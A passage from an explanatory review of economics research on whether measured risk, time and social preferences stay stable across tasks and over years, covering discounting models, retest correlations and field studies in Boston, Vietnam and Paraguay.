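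These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of stability. Barseghyan and colleagues tested whether a household's risk aversion had the same absolute level in each choice, which is the strictest kind. Einav and colleagues mainly examined whether people kept the same rank in risk aversion, relative to others, from one choice to another.

Both studies infer preferences from choices, which also depend on beliefs and habits. A household that overestimates the chance of a burst pipe will buy more home insurance and look more risk-averse than it is. Choices can also agree for reasons that have little to do with risk, for example if an employee always picks the most generous plan. Even so, the studies suggest that small stakes are not the only reason measures disagree in the laboratory. As in the laboratory, choices agree more when the decisions are similar.

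### Predicting what people do

In the Basel and Berlin data, self-ratings predicted risky behaviour better than tasks did. Reports of risky activities such as smoking, drug use and gambling correlated with self-ratings at 0.13 on average and with tasks at 0.03. Correcting for measurement error raises these correlations to about 0.20 and 0.05, so the tasks would predict poorly even without it. Arslan and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and also concluded that tasks generally predict real risk taking less well than self-ratings do.

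The comparison favours self-ratings in two ways. People also report the activities themselves, so their self-image can affect both their ratings and the activities they report. Many of the activities also concern health, whereas the tasks concern money. Testing whether a lottery task predicts how someone invests would be fairer. The advantage of self-ratings also depends on honest answers. Arslan and colleagues note that applicants for a job as a financial manager could easily pretend to be cautious, although they add that people could do the same in a typical low-stakes task.

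Self-ratings of general risk preference have also predicted risk taking less well than some other psychological measures. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) asked 760 people 19 questions about how often they did various risky things. They then compared general risk preference with other possible predictors, such as impulsivity, sensation seeking (the pursuit of new and intense experiences), anxiety and income. General risk preference predicted risk taking on its own, but there was moderate evidence that it added nothing once the other variables were in the model. The strongest predictor was impulsivity, with a standardised coefficient of 0.34, followed by sensation seeking at 0.20 and willingness to take health risks at 0.19.

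Much of the apparent conflict between this finding and R comes from how the two studies classified traits. Frey and colleagues counted scales of impulsivity and sensation seeking among their propensity measures, so those traits could contribute to R. Asp and colleagues treated them as alternatives to risk preference. They also surveyed people only once, so their data can't show whether impulsive people come to see themselves as risk takers or whether a liking for risk makes people act on impulse. Still, given this finding, someone who wants to predict who will drive dangerously or drink too much would do better to ask about impulsivity, or about the particular kind of risk, than to rely on one general question.

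Bagaïni and colleagues found few studies of how well risk measures predict behaviour, and they call for research using outcomes that don't depend on self-report, such as hospital visits, share portfolios and arrest records. The most informative study would give the same people a general self-rating, a self-rating about money and several similar lottery tasks on different days, and then track their investments. Averaging the lottery scores would remove much of the noise. If the average still predicted investments worse than the single question about money, the case for paying people to choose between lotteries would be much weaker.

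## Time preferences across tasks and years

A person's choices about when to be paid can change over time even if her time preferences stay the same. In January, Anna may plan to turn down a smaller payment in the summer and wait for a larger one, then take the smaller one when summer arrives. One widely used model predicts this reversal with two fixed parameters, one for how steeply she discounts the future in general and one for how much extra weight she gives to the present.

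### Two formulas, one choice

In the exponential model, a payment of x dollars that arrives in t months is worth

value = δ^t × x

today, where δ is the monthly discount factor, the share of its value that a payment keeps for each month of waiting. If δ is 0.954, a payment loses 4.6% of its value per month, which amounts to an annual discount rate of 1/0.954^12 − 1 = 76%. As Cheung (2024) notes in an encyclopedia entry, someone who discounts in this way never changes her preference merely because time has passed.

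The quasi-hyperbolic model adds a second parameter, β. *Four days later in Cincinnati* credits Phelps and Pollak (1968) with proposing it and Laibson (1997), among others, with making it popular. The value of a payment is now

value = x if it arrives today
value = β × δ^t × x if it arrives later

If β is below 1, the person has a present bias and discounts every delayed payment by the same extra fraction, whether the delay is a week or a decade. The formula is the same as the exponential one when β is 1.

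Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, estimated the present-bias parameter β at 0.712 and the monthly discount factor δ at 0.954 for visitors to a tax-help centre in Boston. Someone with these values who is offered $35 today or $50 in a month values the $50 at 0.712 × 0.954 × 50 = $33.96, and so takes the $35. Without present bias, they would value the $50 at 0.954 × 50 = $47.70 and wait. If both payments were delayed by six months, β would lower both values by the same proportion, so they would choose the $50. The visitors' choices followed this pattern, with about 55% choosing $35 today over $50 in a month, but only about 40% choosing $35 in six months over $50 in seven.

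When the six months are up, Anna will want the $35 after all, although neither her β nor her δ has changed. As Meier and Sprenger point out, people's choices can be inconsistent even when their parameters are stable. To test whether β and δ are stable, a researcher has to ask the original question again, counting the delays from the new day.

### Asking the same people again

In 2007 and 2008, Meier and Sprenger asked visitors to a centre, most of them on low incomes, to make 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner. The smaller sums ranged from $49 to $14. Kirby (2009) gave students similar choices over about a year, and Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, retested students in Maastricht after a few weeks. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos instead asked parents and other carers of schoolchildren in Athens to rate their own patience from 0 to 10.

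| Study | People measured again | Interval | Incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meier and Sprenger | 203 adults | one year | one choice, for 10% of participants | 0.43 for the switching row, 0.36 for β, 0.25 for δ |
| Kirby | fewer than 50 students | one year | one choice, for one student per session | 0.71 for the discount rate |
| Wölbert and Riedl | 53 students | 5 to 10 weeks | one decision per student | 0.61 to 0.68 for the discount rate |
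| Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos | 80 carers | three yearly waves | none | 18 people gave the same answer every time |

In Boston, average time preferences hardly changed between the two years. The estimate of δ was the same to three decimal places, and β differed by 0.006. Individuals' choices were less stable, though 43% switched from the sooner to the later payment in the same row of a given list both years.

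Meier and Sprenger also correlated the separate choices across the two years and found 0.46. That figure may overstate how well people kept their ranks relative to one another, because it also reflects differences between the questions. In both years, more people waited for $50 when the alternative was $14 than when it was $49. In one of their simulations, simulated people with identical preferences and a moderate amount of error produced a correlation of 0.45. The figure for the switching row combines three lists and may be inflated in the same way. The correlations for β and δ, which are calculated across people and not questions, are lower.

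Kirby's correlation of 0.71 is much higher, but with so few students its 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Wölbert and Riedl's students answered 27 questions in three sets, and their discount rates from the different sets correlated at 0.80 or more within one session. The retest correlations were lower, so something changed over the weeks that a second set of questions on the same day would not have revealed.

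The Athens result is harder to compare because Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos did not report correlations. The average rating barely changed (6.6, 6.7 and 6.5). They concluded that individuals' preferences were unstable because the size of people's changes varied significantly, but random error would also cause such variation. Eighteen of the 80 participants gave the same rating every year, whereas we would expect only one or two to do so if answers in different years were unrelated and followed a bell curve with the same spread.

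*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) gathered 262 measures of discounting from 39 independent samples. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* found retest correlations between 0.52 and 0.59 for delayed rewards. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos describe two studies in which average choices changed over time. In Halevy (2015), 130 students were more impatient on average when asked again four weeks later. In Anokhin and colleagues (2011), 606 twins chose between $7 at once and $10 in a week, first at age 12 and again at 14. They tended to make the same choice both times, but fewer took the $7 at 14.

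Most of these correlations are well above 0.25, the reliability that Bagaïni and colleagues found for behavioural measures of risk preference, though the one for δ in Boston is no higher. One likely reason is that people vary widely in how they choose between earlier and later payments, and a wide spread of true scores raises reliability. In Boston, 23% never chose to wait and 16% always did. The studies also differ in task length and in the time between sessions. Wölbert and Riedl's students made choices about 20 lotteries, and their risk aversion correlated at 0.77 across the two sessions, so longer tasks and shorter gaps may explain much of the apparent advantage of time preferences.

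### Whether present bias is as stable as the discount rate

Meier and Sprenger found a higher retest correlation for β than for δ, but the 95% intervals overlap (about 0.24 to 0.48 for β and 0.11 to 0.37 for δ). Both parameters were less repeatable than the overall discount rates in the two student samples. Wölbert and Riedl found no present bias on average, so they could not say much about its stability. Their students were equally patient whether the sooner payment came that day, the next day or in two weeks.

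One statistical reason to expect a poor retest correlation for β is that it depends on the difference between two answers. Suppose Anna values $50 at $35 if she has to wait a month from today, and at $44 if the month-long wait starts in six months. Her β is 35/44 = 0.80. If she carelessly gives $40 as the second answer, her β rises to 0.88 and her measured present bias, 1 − β, falls by about two fifths. More generally, if two scores with the same variance each have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate with each other at 0.6, the reliability of their difference is only (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25.

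The limits of a choice list can also make present bias look more stable than it is. Someone who refuses to wait in all 22 of Meier and Sprenger's choices shows no sign of treating today differently from six months ahead. But their formula gives her a β of about 0.58, which indicates strong present bias, because the list with the six-month delay went down to $14 and the other two stopped at $22. If she refuses everything again a year later, she gets the same β, and her present bias looks perfectly stable. Since 23% of the sample refused every delay, such cases could account for some of the 0.36 correlation. Present-bias scores are therefore probably less dependable than overall discount rates, but it is unclear whether people's underlying present bias changes more.

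### Why published rates run from zero to thousands of percent

Meier and Sprenger cite a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) that found annual discount rates from 0% to thousands of percent. The reviewers attributed at least part of this range to differences in method and the people studied. The choice of delay alone can produce much of it. The table gives the annual rate a researcher would calculate for Anna with the exponential formula. Her β is 0.712 and her monthly δ is 0.954 throughout.

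| Sooner payment | Later payment | Calculated annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| today | in one month | about 10,300% |
| today | in six months | 247% |
| today | in one year | 147% |
| in six months | in seven months | 76% |

When the delay is one month, the formula treats the one-off 29% loss from present bias as a monthly loss and compounds it 12 times, whereas it counts the loss only once when the delay is one year.

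Compounding also magnifies small differences between people. The median student in Wölbert and Riedl's study had a daily discount rate of 0.82%, which compounds to about 1,900% a year. She took 19 euros at once over 25 euros in 53 days, but waited 29 days for 35 euros rather than take 24. If she had also waited for the 25 euros, that single answer, with 6 euros at stake, would have lowered her annual rate to about 250%. Ignoring the curvature of her utility would raise the estimated rate further, and confusion about a complicated choice can also look like impatience.

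The levels are therefore of little use outside the task that produced them. An economist who applied this experiment's 1,900% to pensions would predict that nobody saves. People's ranks carry over to other tasks better than the levels do. If everybody had the same β, a shorter delay would raise everyone's calculated rate without changing their order. But people with different values of β can change places, because β affects the calculated rate more over short delays. The levels can also be repeatable if the procedure stays the same, as the Boston averages were, so it is unlikely that the huge range in the literature comes mainly from preferences drifting from year to year.

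### Budgets, auctions and questions about patience

In a price list, participants must take all the money on one date, whereas the convex time budget from Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) lets them split it between dates. Anna might get 100 tokens, each worth 1 euro today or 1.20 euros in a year, and take 48 euros today and 62.40 euros later. Somebody who cared only about the discounted total would put every token on one date. Researchers can estimate the curvature of utility together with impatience from how people split the tokens and how the split changes with the exchange rate.

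According to Wölbert and Riedl, Andreoni and Sprenger found no sign of hyperbolic discounting with this method, whereas the Boston lists implied a strong present bias. This difference doesn't show that the budgets removed an artefact of the lists, because Wölbert and Riedl found no present bias either when they used simple choices between two payments. Andreoni and Sprenger also gave participants calendar dates instead of waiting times, and earlier research had found that dates can reduce hyperbolic discounting. A fair comparison would give the same people both formats, with the same dates, sums and method of payment.

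Different tasks measuring time preferences for money seem to rank people similarly. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* compared a standard questionnaire with two new phone-based measures, in which people selected either a time or an amount. Among 97 participants, the three measures correlated at 0.57 to 0.76 in the first phase and 0.41 to 0.72 in the second. The risk tasks in Basel and Berlin agreed much less, although they varied more in design. *Delay discounting rates are temporally stable* used a less familiar method, auctions in which 53 staff and students at an Australian university bid for delayed payments. Their discount rates correlated at 0.75 over two weeks, so tasks that don't consist of choices can also be repeatable.

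In two studies, answers to questions about patience were almost unrelated to choices about delayed money. Wölbert and Riedl's discount rates correlated at −0.03 with a standard impulsiveness questionnaire and at 0.01 with the statement "I am more interested in the present than in the future". *The Digital Marshmallow Test (DMT) Diagnostic and Monitoring Mobile Health App* reported retest correlations of about 0.4 after three weeks for choices about delayed money, but no association between those choices and any self-report. Measurement error can't explain correlations this close to zero when the choices are fairly repeatable. As with risk, self-descriptions and tasks probably capture different things. A person may think of herself as patient because she is calm in traffic, yet still take $35 today over a larger amount later.

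### Whether dated money measures impatience at all

A common objection is that choices between sums of money reflect what people can borrow and whom they trust. Suppose Anna has a credit card that charges 20% a year. Even if she badly wants cash now, she should turn down the $35 and wait for the $50, since she can borrow $35 on the card, repay about $35.60 a month later and keep over $14. If she has no credit and an overdue bill, she may take the $35 even though she is patient. In both cases, her choice would depend on her finances. Meier and Sprenger mention a study by Krupka and Stephens (2013) in which discount rates, measured with hypothetical questions, rose during the high inflation of the 1970s. We would expect this if people's answers followed market conditions.

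Distrust can be impossible to distinguish from present bias. If Anna has no present bias but believes any delayed payment has a 71% chance of arriving, she will answer exactly like a trusting person with a β of 0.71.

Careful payment procedures can address much of the concern about trust. Meier and Sprenger filled out money orders in front of the winners and sealed them in stamped envelopes, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston guaranteed the payments. They mailed even the payments due that day, so any distrust of the post affected both options. But this meant no payment was immediate, which may have hidden some present bias.

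Defenders of the measures can reply to the objection about borrowing that most people don't treat these choices as loans. More than half of the Boston participants took $35 over $50 in a month, giving up interest of 43% a month, which makes no financial sense for anyone with ordinary credit. The participants' tax records provide another test, because answers that mainly reflected a need for cash should have changed when people's finances did. Over a quarter of the returning participants had seen their income rise by at least 30%, and 17% had seen it fall by as much. But income, unemployment, refunds and other characteristics together explained only 3% to 8% of the variation in how answers changed, and unemployed people seemed, if anything, to have become more patient. The reply is only partly convincing, since tax returns don't show whether someone was out of cash or had a bill due soon,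 and random error makes small changes in answers hard to predict from anything.

Rewards other than money provide a better test because people can't easily borrow against next week's snack or chores. If access to credit hides impatience in money tasks, present bias should be stronger for these other rewards. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and found that it is. After they corrected for selective reporting, β was 0.938 for money (95% interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857), which means that any delay reduces the value of money by about 6% and the value of other rewards by about 25%. Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption.

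The money figure is less settled than its narrow interval suggests. In an earlier version of the analysis, Wang and co-authors estimated it at 0.87 (interval 0.82 to 0.92) after correcting for selective reporting. They found that estimates also varied with the participants, location, elicitation method and payment method. Studies of money and of other rewards may differ in these respects too, so the type of reward may not explain the whole gap between 0.938 and 0.750.

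Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020) did not reproduce the gap in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, an experiment that gave both kinds of reward to each of 697 pupils from low-income families at Chinese high schools. When the pupils chose on the day of the sooner payment instead of in advance, they took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on that day. Cheung and colleagues suggest that other studies may have missed present bias for money because their participants were richer and had fewer problems of self-control. A pupil with no way to borrow might also just need the cash. Individual pupils' present bias for money and for food correlated moderately, so the money task doesn't only measure reactions to interest rates.

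### Predicting saving, debt and health

Discount rates for money predict financial behaviour better than they predict most other behaviour. In earlier work, Meier and Sprenger linked them to borrowing and credit default. Wölbert and Riedl cite Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), who found that present-biased people were more interested in a savings account that restricted withdrawals. But researchers found only very weak relationships between these discount rates and exercise or smoking.

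In Wölbert and Riedl's own data, students with higher discount rates were more likely to say that they rarely saved (a correlation of 0.19) and that they spent more than they earned (0.18). A second sample showed a similar pattern. These correlations are weak, and correcting for error in the discount rates would raise the 0.19 only to about 0.23. Wölbert and Riedl suggest that patience depends on the area of life, so someone can worry a lot about her future health but little about her future finances.

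If that is right, choices about food should predict body weight better than choices about money do. But in the 2020 version of the study, the Chinese pupils' choices about money predicted body mass index, drinking, smoking and school results better than their choices about food did. The abstract of the published version reports only that both measures predicted behaviour such as alcohol consumption and academic performance. The food measure may be noisy because it also depends on how much a pupil likes the snack on offer and how hungry she is that day. Repeating the food task on several days would show whether the average score predicts body weight better than the money task does.

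## Social preferences across games, surveys and years

How much Anna gives to a stranger in an experiment can depend on both how much she cares about him and what she expects him to do. This makes social preferences harder to measure than attitudes to a lottery, because an experimenter can tell participants a lottery's odds but not how other people will behave.

### Three games and one weight

Most experiments on social preferences use some version of these games:

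- In the dictator game, as before, Anna decides how much money to give to a stranger.
- In the trust game, she receives 10 euros and can send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples what she sends, and the partner decides how much to return.
- In the public-goods game, she and three others each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four.

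If all four players put in everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But Anna gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token she puts in, so she always earns more by keeping it.

Economists can describe her concern for somebody else with a single weight:

utility = own payoff + w × other person's payoff

Here w is also the most she would pay to raise the other person's payoff by one euro. Suppose she can have 10 euros while a stranger gets 2, or 8 euros while he gets 6. If she picks the second option, she gives up 2 euros so that he gains 4, so her w is at least 0.5. One choice gives only this lower limit, so an experimenter has to vary how much she gives up per euro he gains to estimate w more precisely.

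The same weight should predict what she does in other games. In the public-goods game, each token she contributes costs her 0.6 tokens net and gives the other players 1.2 in total. If she gives each of them the same weight, w, she should contribute when w is above 0.5.

In the trust game, how much she expects her partner to return can matter more than her w. Suppose she doesn't care about him at all. If she expects him to return half of what he receives, each euro she sends brings back 1.50 euros, so she should send all 10. If she expects him to return a quarter, each euro brings back only 75 cents, so she should send nothing. Two equally selfish people can therefore look like the most and the least generous players. If she expects a quarter back, a w of just over 0.11 would be enough to make her send everything, because each euro she sends leaves her 25 cents worse off and her partner 2.25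 euros better off. The amount she sends also depends on her attitude to risk, because her partner may keep it all.

### Stable shares, less stable people

In *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012) asked players of the public-goods game how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. This reduced the influence of players' beliefs about what others would contribute. Players who gave more when others gave more were classed as conditional cooperators, and those who always gave nothing as free riders. The study ran the game three times over five months with 72 people, four of whom dropped out before the last wave.

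| Type | First wave | After 2½ months | After 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| Free riders | 25% | 19% | 19% |
| Others | 17% | 21% | 25% |

These shares barely changed, but many individuals switched type. Of the 18 free riders in the first wave, only eight were still free riders in the second. Nine had become conditional cooperators and one had moved to the "other" group. Six people had started to free-ride.

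About two thirds of the participants kept their type from one wave to the next. Because most people were conditional cooperators, about 43% would have done so if everyone had drawn a new type at random. Half of the participants had the same type in all three waves, compared with about 22% by chance. Individuals' types are therefore partly stable, but much less so than the steady shares of each type suggest.

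Most of the switching is probably not a lasting change in people's attitudes. Muller and colleagues (2008), cited by Volk and colleagues, had 60 people play a similar game five times in one session, and 67% kept their type from one game to the next. If people switch about as often within a session as over ten weeks, error or experimentation can account for most of the switching.

Volk and colleagues also tried to predict the type of each of the 68 participants in the last wave. Guessing that everyone was a conditional cooperator would have been right for 56% of them, and guessing that everyone had kept their type from the second wave would have been right for 69%. A model based only on a ten-item personality questionnaire was right for 66%. The best model combined earlier types with agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth and a tendency to cooperate, and was right for 71%,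 one more person than guessing that nobody had changed.

Brosig and colleagues (2007) found less stability in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate, but each earns more by not cooperating. Cooperation declined as the same 40 students repeated the game. According to Volk and colleagues, 43% of the students gave the same response all three times, and all of those students were selfish. This may be due more to the game than to selfish people having more stable preferences, since someone who already gives nothing can't become less generous when others learn that selfishness earns more.

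Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, also found stable types, with a more detailed model. They gave 174 Swiss university students a series of choices between two ways of dividing money with another person, and estimated how much weight each student put on the other's payoff. They allowed this weight to depend on whether the student was better or worse off than the other person, and on whether that person had been kind or unkind. They then fitted a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population consists of a few types and estimates each type's parameters, its size, and the probability that a given person belongs to it.

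A model with three types of people fit the data best, and none of the types was purely selfish. Strong altruists, about 40% of the students, would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when they were better off than that person, and 19 cents when they were worse off. Moderate altruists, about 50%, would pay 15 cents when better off and 7 cents when worse off. The remaining 10% would pay nothing to help, but when they were worse off they would pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from the other person.

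Bruhin and colleagues report that their three types were stable over time, and so was which type each person belonged to. But with two or four types instead of three, the assignments were more ambiguous and the types' preferences changed a lot between measurements. The three types may also be specific to students. In a study of 3,500 people in Germany that Bruhin and colleagues cite (Kerschbamer and Müller, 2017), about two thirds disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind, a pattern that none of the student types showed.

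Averages can also shift when a shock affects a whole population. Castillo and Hernandez (2025), in *Persistence of individual and social preferences in rural settings*, interviewed 1,262 smallholder households four times between 2019 and 2022. During the COVID-19 pandemic, trust in other people and perceptions of their generosity declined over three years, while a shift in risk tolerance lasted two years. The households may have cared about others as much as before but come to expect less of them.

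### Paying for a bridge

Evidence from outside the laboratory is rarer because researchers seldom have records of how the same people responded to comparable requests for help years apart. *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam, 2012) reports such a case from a Vietnamese hamlet of about 200 households that needed a bridge.

In 2005, representatives of the hamlet went from door to door asking for money, and showed each household a list of what others had given. They raised enough for a wooden bridge, which soon decayed. In 2009, an aid organisation gave every household 400,000 dong (about 20 dollars) and let it contribute any part of the money anonymously to a concrete bridge. In 2010, the hamlet council asked for days of labour to connect the new bridge to the road. In 2011, the researchers gave each household 200,000 dong for a public-goods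 game unrelated to the bridge.

How much households gave depended heavily on the situation. In 2005, 46% gave nothing, compared with 2% in 2009, when they were giving away money they had just received. The table shows the correlations between households' contributions.

| | 2009, money | 2010, labour | 2011, game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, money | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 2009, money | | 0.22 | 0.28 |
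| 2010, labour | | | 0.14 |

The highest correlation is between giving money in 2005 and giving labour in 2010, although one might expect some households to give mainly one or the other. In both cases people gave from their own resources, and their neighbours could find out what they gave. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that part of what persisted was sensitivity to social pressure, which is different from concern for others.

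Households that use the bridge a lot also have a selfish reason to contribute every time, but this can't explain the correlation between contributions and the game. After the researchers adjusted for bridge use and other household characteristics, that correlation was still 0.19 for contributions in 2005 and 0.28 for those in 2009. The correlation between labour and the game disappeared after the same adjustment.

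Carlsson and colleagues argue that these correlations are large, because even perfectly stable types can produce very small ones. Suppose half the population never gives to charity and the other half gives to one request in five. Only 10% of people then give to any one charity, and the correlation between gifts to two charities is 0.11, although nobody's type changes. But this example assumes that generous people rarely give, whereas at least 95% of the households gave something in 2009 and in 2011. The example also counts against their argument, because if a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with perfect stability, a correlation of 0.20 is weak evidence for it.

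The long gaps between the contributions can reduce the effect of moral licensing, in which people sometimes allow themselves to be more selfish just after doing something generous. If Anna gives away 8 euros on Monday and feels entitled to keep everything on Tuesday, a quick retest will make her social preferences look unstable. A short interval is therefore not always the best way to isolate random error in measures of generosity.

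### The same people in different games

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) gave the same people a dictator game, a public-goods game, a prisoner's dilemma and an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. They tested a model of inequality aversion, in which people dislike having either less or more than others. According to Carlsson and colleagues, the model explained the group's behaviour reasonably well and individuals' behaviour considerably less well. About a third of the participants consistently followed a plausible norm across the games.

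A model can correctly predict how a group behaves while being wrong about its members, just as an average can stay steady while individuals change. If a model predicts that 40% of players will cooperate in each of two games, and 40% do, its group prediction is correct even if none of the players who cooperated in the first game cooperate in the second.

The types that Bruhin and colleagues found lead to a similar problem. Suppose Anna is a strong altruist, with a w of 0.86 when she is ahead and 0.19 when she is behind, and the other three players in the public-goods game each contribute 10 tokens. While she has contributed fewer than 10, she is ahead of them, and her w is above the 0.5 that makes another token worthwhile. Once she has matched them, another token would put her behind, where her w is too low, so she would stop at 10 and look like a conditional cooperator. A moderate altruist's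 w never reaches 0.5, so he would give nothing.

On this reasoning, about 40% of people should be conditional cooperators and 60% free riders. Volk and colleagues found 56% to 60% conditional cooperators and 19% to 25% free riders. The two groups had different participants, the calculation ignores reciprocity, and Volk and colleagues counted people as conditional cooperators even if they responded only weakly to others. Still, the mismatch is large enough to suggest that weights estimated in one game don't accurately predict behavior in another.

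Bruhin and colleagues tested this kind of transfer directly by using the types to predict what the same students did in other games. The predictions were much better than those from demographic and personality variables, and almost as good as those from separate estimates for each student, which needed 640 parameters instead of 12. This is perhaps partly because the individual estimates contain a lot of error. One prediction was clearly wrong. Students who put no positive weight on others' payoffs should never return money in a trust game, but they did when it was not too expensive.

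Other researchers argue for a general tendency to cooperate, similar to the general risk factor R. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that the same American online workers tended to cooperate in different games, and called this a "cooperative phenotype". *Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) reports positive correlations across games among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. People who cooperated more also trusted strangers more, and behaviour was about equally stable over time in Norway and the United States. In a sample of 7,000, however, even a correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant. A weak general tendency could therefore exist alongside the poor individual predictions that Blanco and her co-authors found.

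The link between games and behaviour outside the laboratory also looks weak. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared people's choices in several games with their behaviour when given a chance to help in everyday situations, and with their reports of past behaviour. The games explained both poorly. Carlsson and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier studies. In one study, giving in a dictator game had a fairly weak positive correlation with real donations to charity, and in another, some measures of altruism had a negative correlation. Karlan (2005) found that people in Peru who returned more money in a trust game were more likely to repay their loans, but the amount people sent was unrelated to repayment. This makes sense if returning money, like repaying a loan, means honouring the trust of someone who has already handed over money, while sending it partly means taking a risk.

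### Risk, time and social preferences in rural Paraguay

Chuang and Schechter (2015) compared all three types of preferences in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*. They first reviewed studies that repeated an experimental measure with the same people over periods ranging from a few days to six years.

| Preference | Range of correlations, all studies | Studies with at least 100 people |
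|---|---|---|
| Risk | −0.38 to 0.68 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| Time | 0.004 to 0.75 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Social | −0.15 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

The ranges overlap too much to rank the three families. The lowest figure for risk comes from 23 American farmers, and the highest for social preferences from 22 German students. The Vietnamese study, in its later published version, was the only study of social preferences with at least 100 participants. Chuang and Schechter saw no clear difference between short and long intervals, between students and other people, or between real and hypothetical payoffs. They also warned that researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up the result, and journals are less likely to accept it, so the published figures are probably too high.

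They then analysed their own data from 15 Paraguayan villages, collected in 2002, 2007, 2009 and 2010. In the surveys, villagers said how many people they trusted in the world, in the village and among their close neighbours. They also said whether they thought fellow villagers would take advantage of them, and whether it was bad to buy stolen goods. The games were a trust game in 2002, four dictator games in 2007 and again in 2009, and a game of reward and punishment in 2010.

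Their main conclusion is that answers to the social survey questions were quite stable over almost a decade, while experimental measures of risk, time and social preferences were not. The pattern is more complicated when the correlations are averaged by period.

| Measure | 2002 to 2007 | 2007 to 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Social survey questions | 0.17 (123 people) | 0.39 (49 people) |
| Social games | 0.27 (103 people, different games) | −0.01 (33 to 41 people, similar games) |
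| Risk | 0.07 (140 people, different tasks) | −0.06 (49 people, same questions) |
| Time | not measured in 2002 | 0.43 (49 people, same questions) |

The survey questions had a clear advantage over the games only between 2007 and 2009, when the researchers returned to just the two smallest villages. Over the longer period, with more people, the games did at least as well. The only eight-year survey comparison uses the question about trust in the village, which 39 people answered in both 2002 and 2010. Their answers correlated at 0.44, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.66. Answers to the same question correlated at only 0.14 between 2002 and 2007, so the 0.44 may be partly luck.

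Time preferences were more stable than the main conclusion suggests. Their correlation of 0.43 is similar to those for the survey questions among the same 49 people. It may depend on a few extreme answers, however. Villagers said how much money they would need in a month's time instead of 50,000 guaraníes now, and their answers ranged from 75,000 to 5 million. After Chuang and Schechter controlled for income, age and other characteristics, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

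Small samples are one likely reason for the poor results of the repeated dictator games. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 41 people would find a statistically significant one only about half the time. Sample size matters less for risk, since 140 people took part in both 2002 and 2007, but the 95% interval for the correlation still runs from about −0.10 to 0.23. That range includes the average correlation of 0.20 that Bagaïni and colleagues found between different behavioural measures of risk, so the Paraguayan result is low but not far from what researchers have found elsewhere.

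The tasks also changed. In 2002, villagers bet real money on the roll of a die, with up to two thirds of a day's wage at stake, and in 2007 they answered hypothetical questions about a sure sum and a lottery. Comparing those years therefore tests convergent validity as well as stability. Chuang and Schechter point out that repeating the same task didn't raise the correlations. But even the repeated dictator games were not quite the same, because the experimenters added a random amount to what the recipient got in 2007 but not in 2009. The average gift in the anonymous game fell from 5,080 guaraníes in 2007 to 2,510 in 2009, out of 14,000 in both years.

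Chuang and Schechter put more emphasis on schooling. The villagers had a median of five years of education, and many seem not to have understood the questions about risk. In 2007, 19% of them, and in 2009, 27%, preferred 50,000 guaraníes for sure to an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, though the second option could never leave them worse off. If just as many confused people picked the better option by luck, 38% did not understand the question in 2007 and 54% did not in 2009. Risk preferences were no more stable when Chuang and Schechter left out the people who chose the worse option, or when they looked only at the better-educated half of the sample, who still had little schooling. But for time preferences, the correlation came entirely from the younger and more educated villagers.

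Low schooling alone can't explain unstable measurements, because 59% of the household heads in the Vietnamese hamlet had not gone beyond fifth grade, and their contributions were still correlated years apart. Among 961 people on the edges of Malian towns, time preferences measured a week apart correlated at 0.61 to 0.67. People with little schooling may find abstract questions about probabilities particularly hard, whereas a request to help pay for a bridge needs no explanation.

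Changes in people's circumstances don't seem to explain the instability either. In Paraguay, changes in income and thefts had no consistent relationship with survey answers or game choices, although people who had illness in their household gave less in the dictator games. The researchers asked about the past year, so they could have missed effects that lasted only a few weeks.

The survey questions also may not measure social preferences at all. When Anna says that she trusts most of her neighbours, she may be describing them accurately, in which case her answer will stay the same as long as they do. The results are consistent with this, since answers about trust in people in general were the least stable of the three trust measures in both periods, and a villager's closest neighbours are likely to be the same people five years later. Chuang and Schechter acknowledge that trust partly reflects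 beliefs, and they tried to account for differences between villages, but this doesn't remove differences between one person's neighbours and another's.

Earlier games may also have affected later choices by changing villagers' beliefs. Villagers whose partners had returned more in 2002 tended to give more in 2007, though none of these effects on giving remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. They did not give more gifts in everyday life, so Chuang and Schechter think they had learned what was normal in the experiments. One man who had sent everything in the 2002 trust game and received nothing back told a researcher in 2007 that he remembered it and had learned his lesson. If he gave less that day, his score would count as evidence of an unstable social preference, even if he cared about his fellow villagers as much as before.

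## Why the same person answers differently when the question changes

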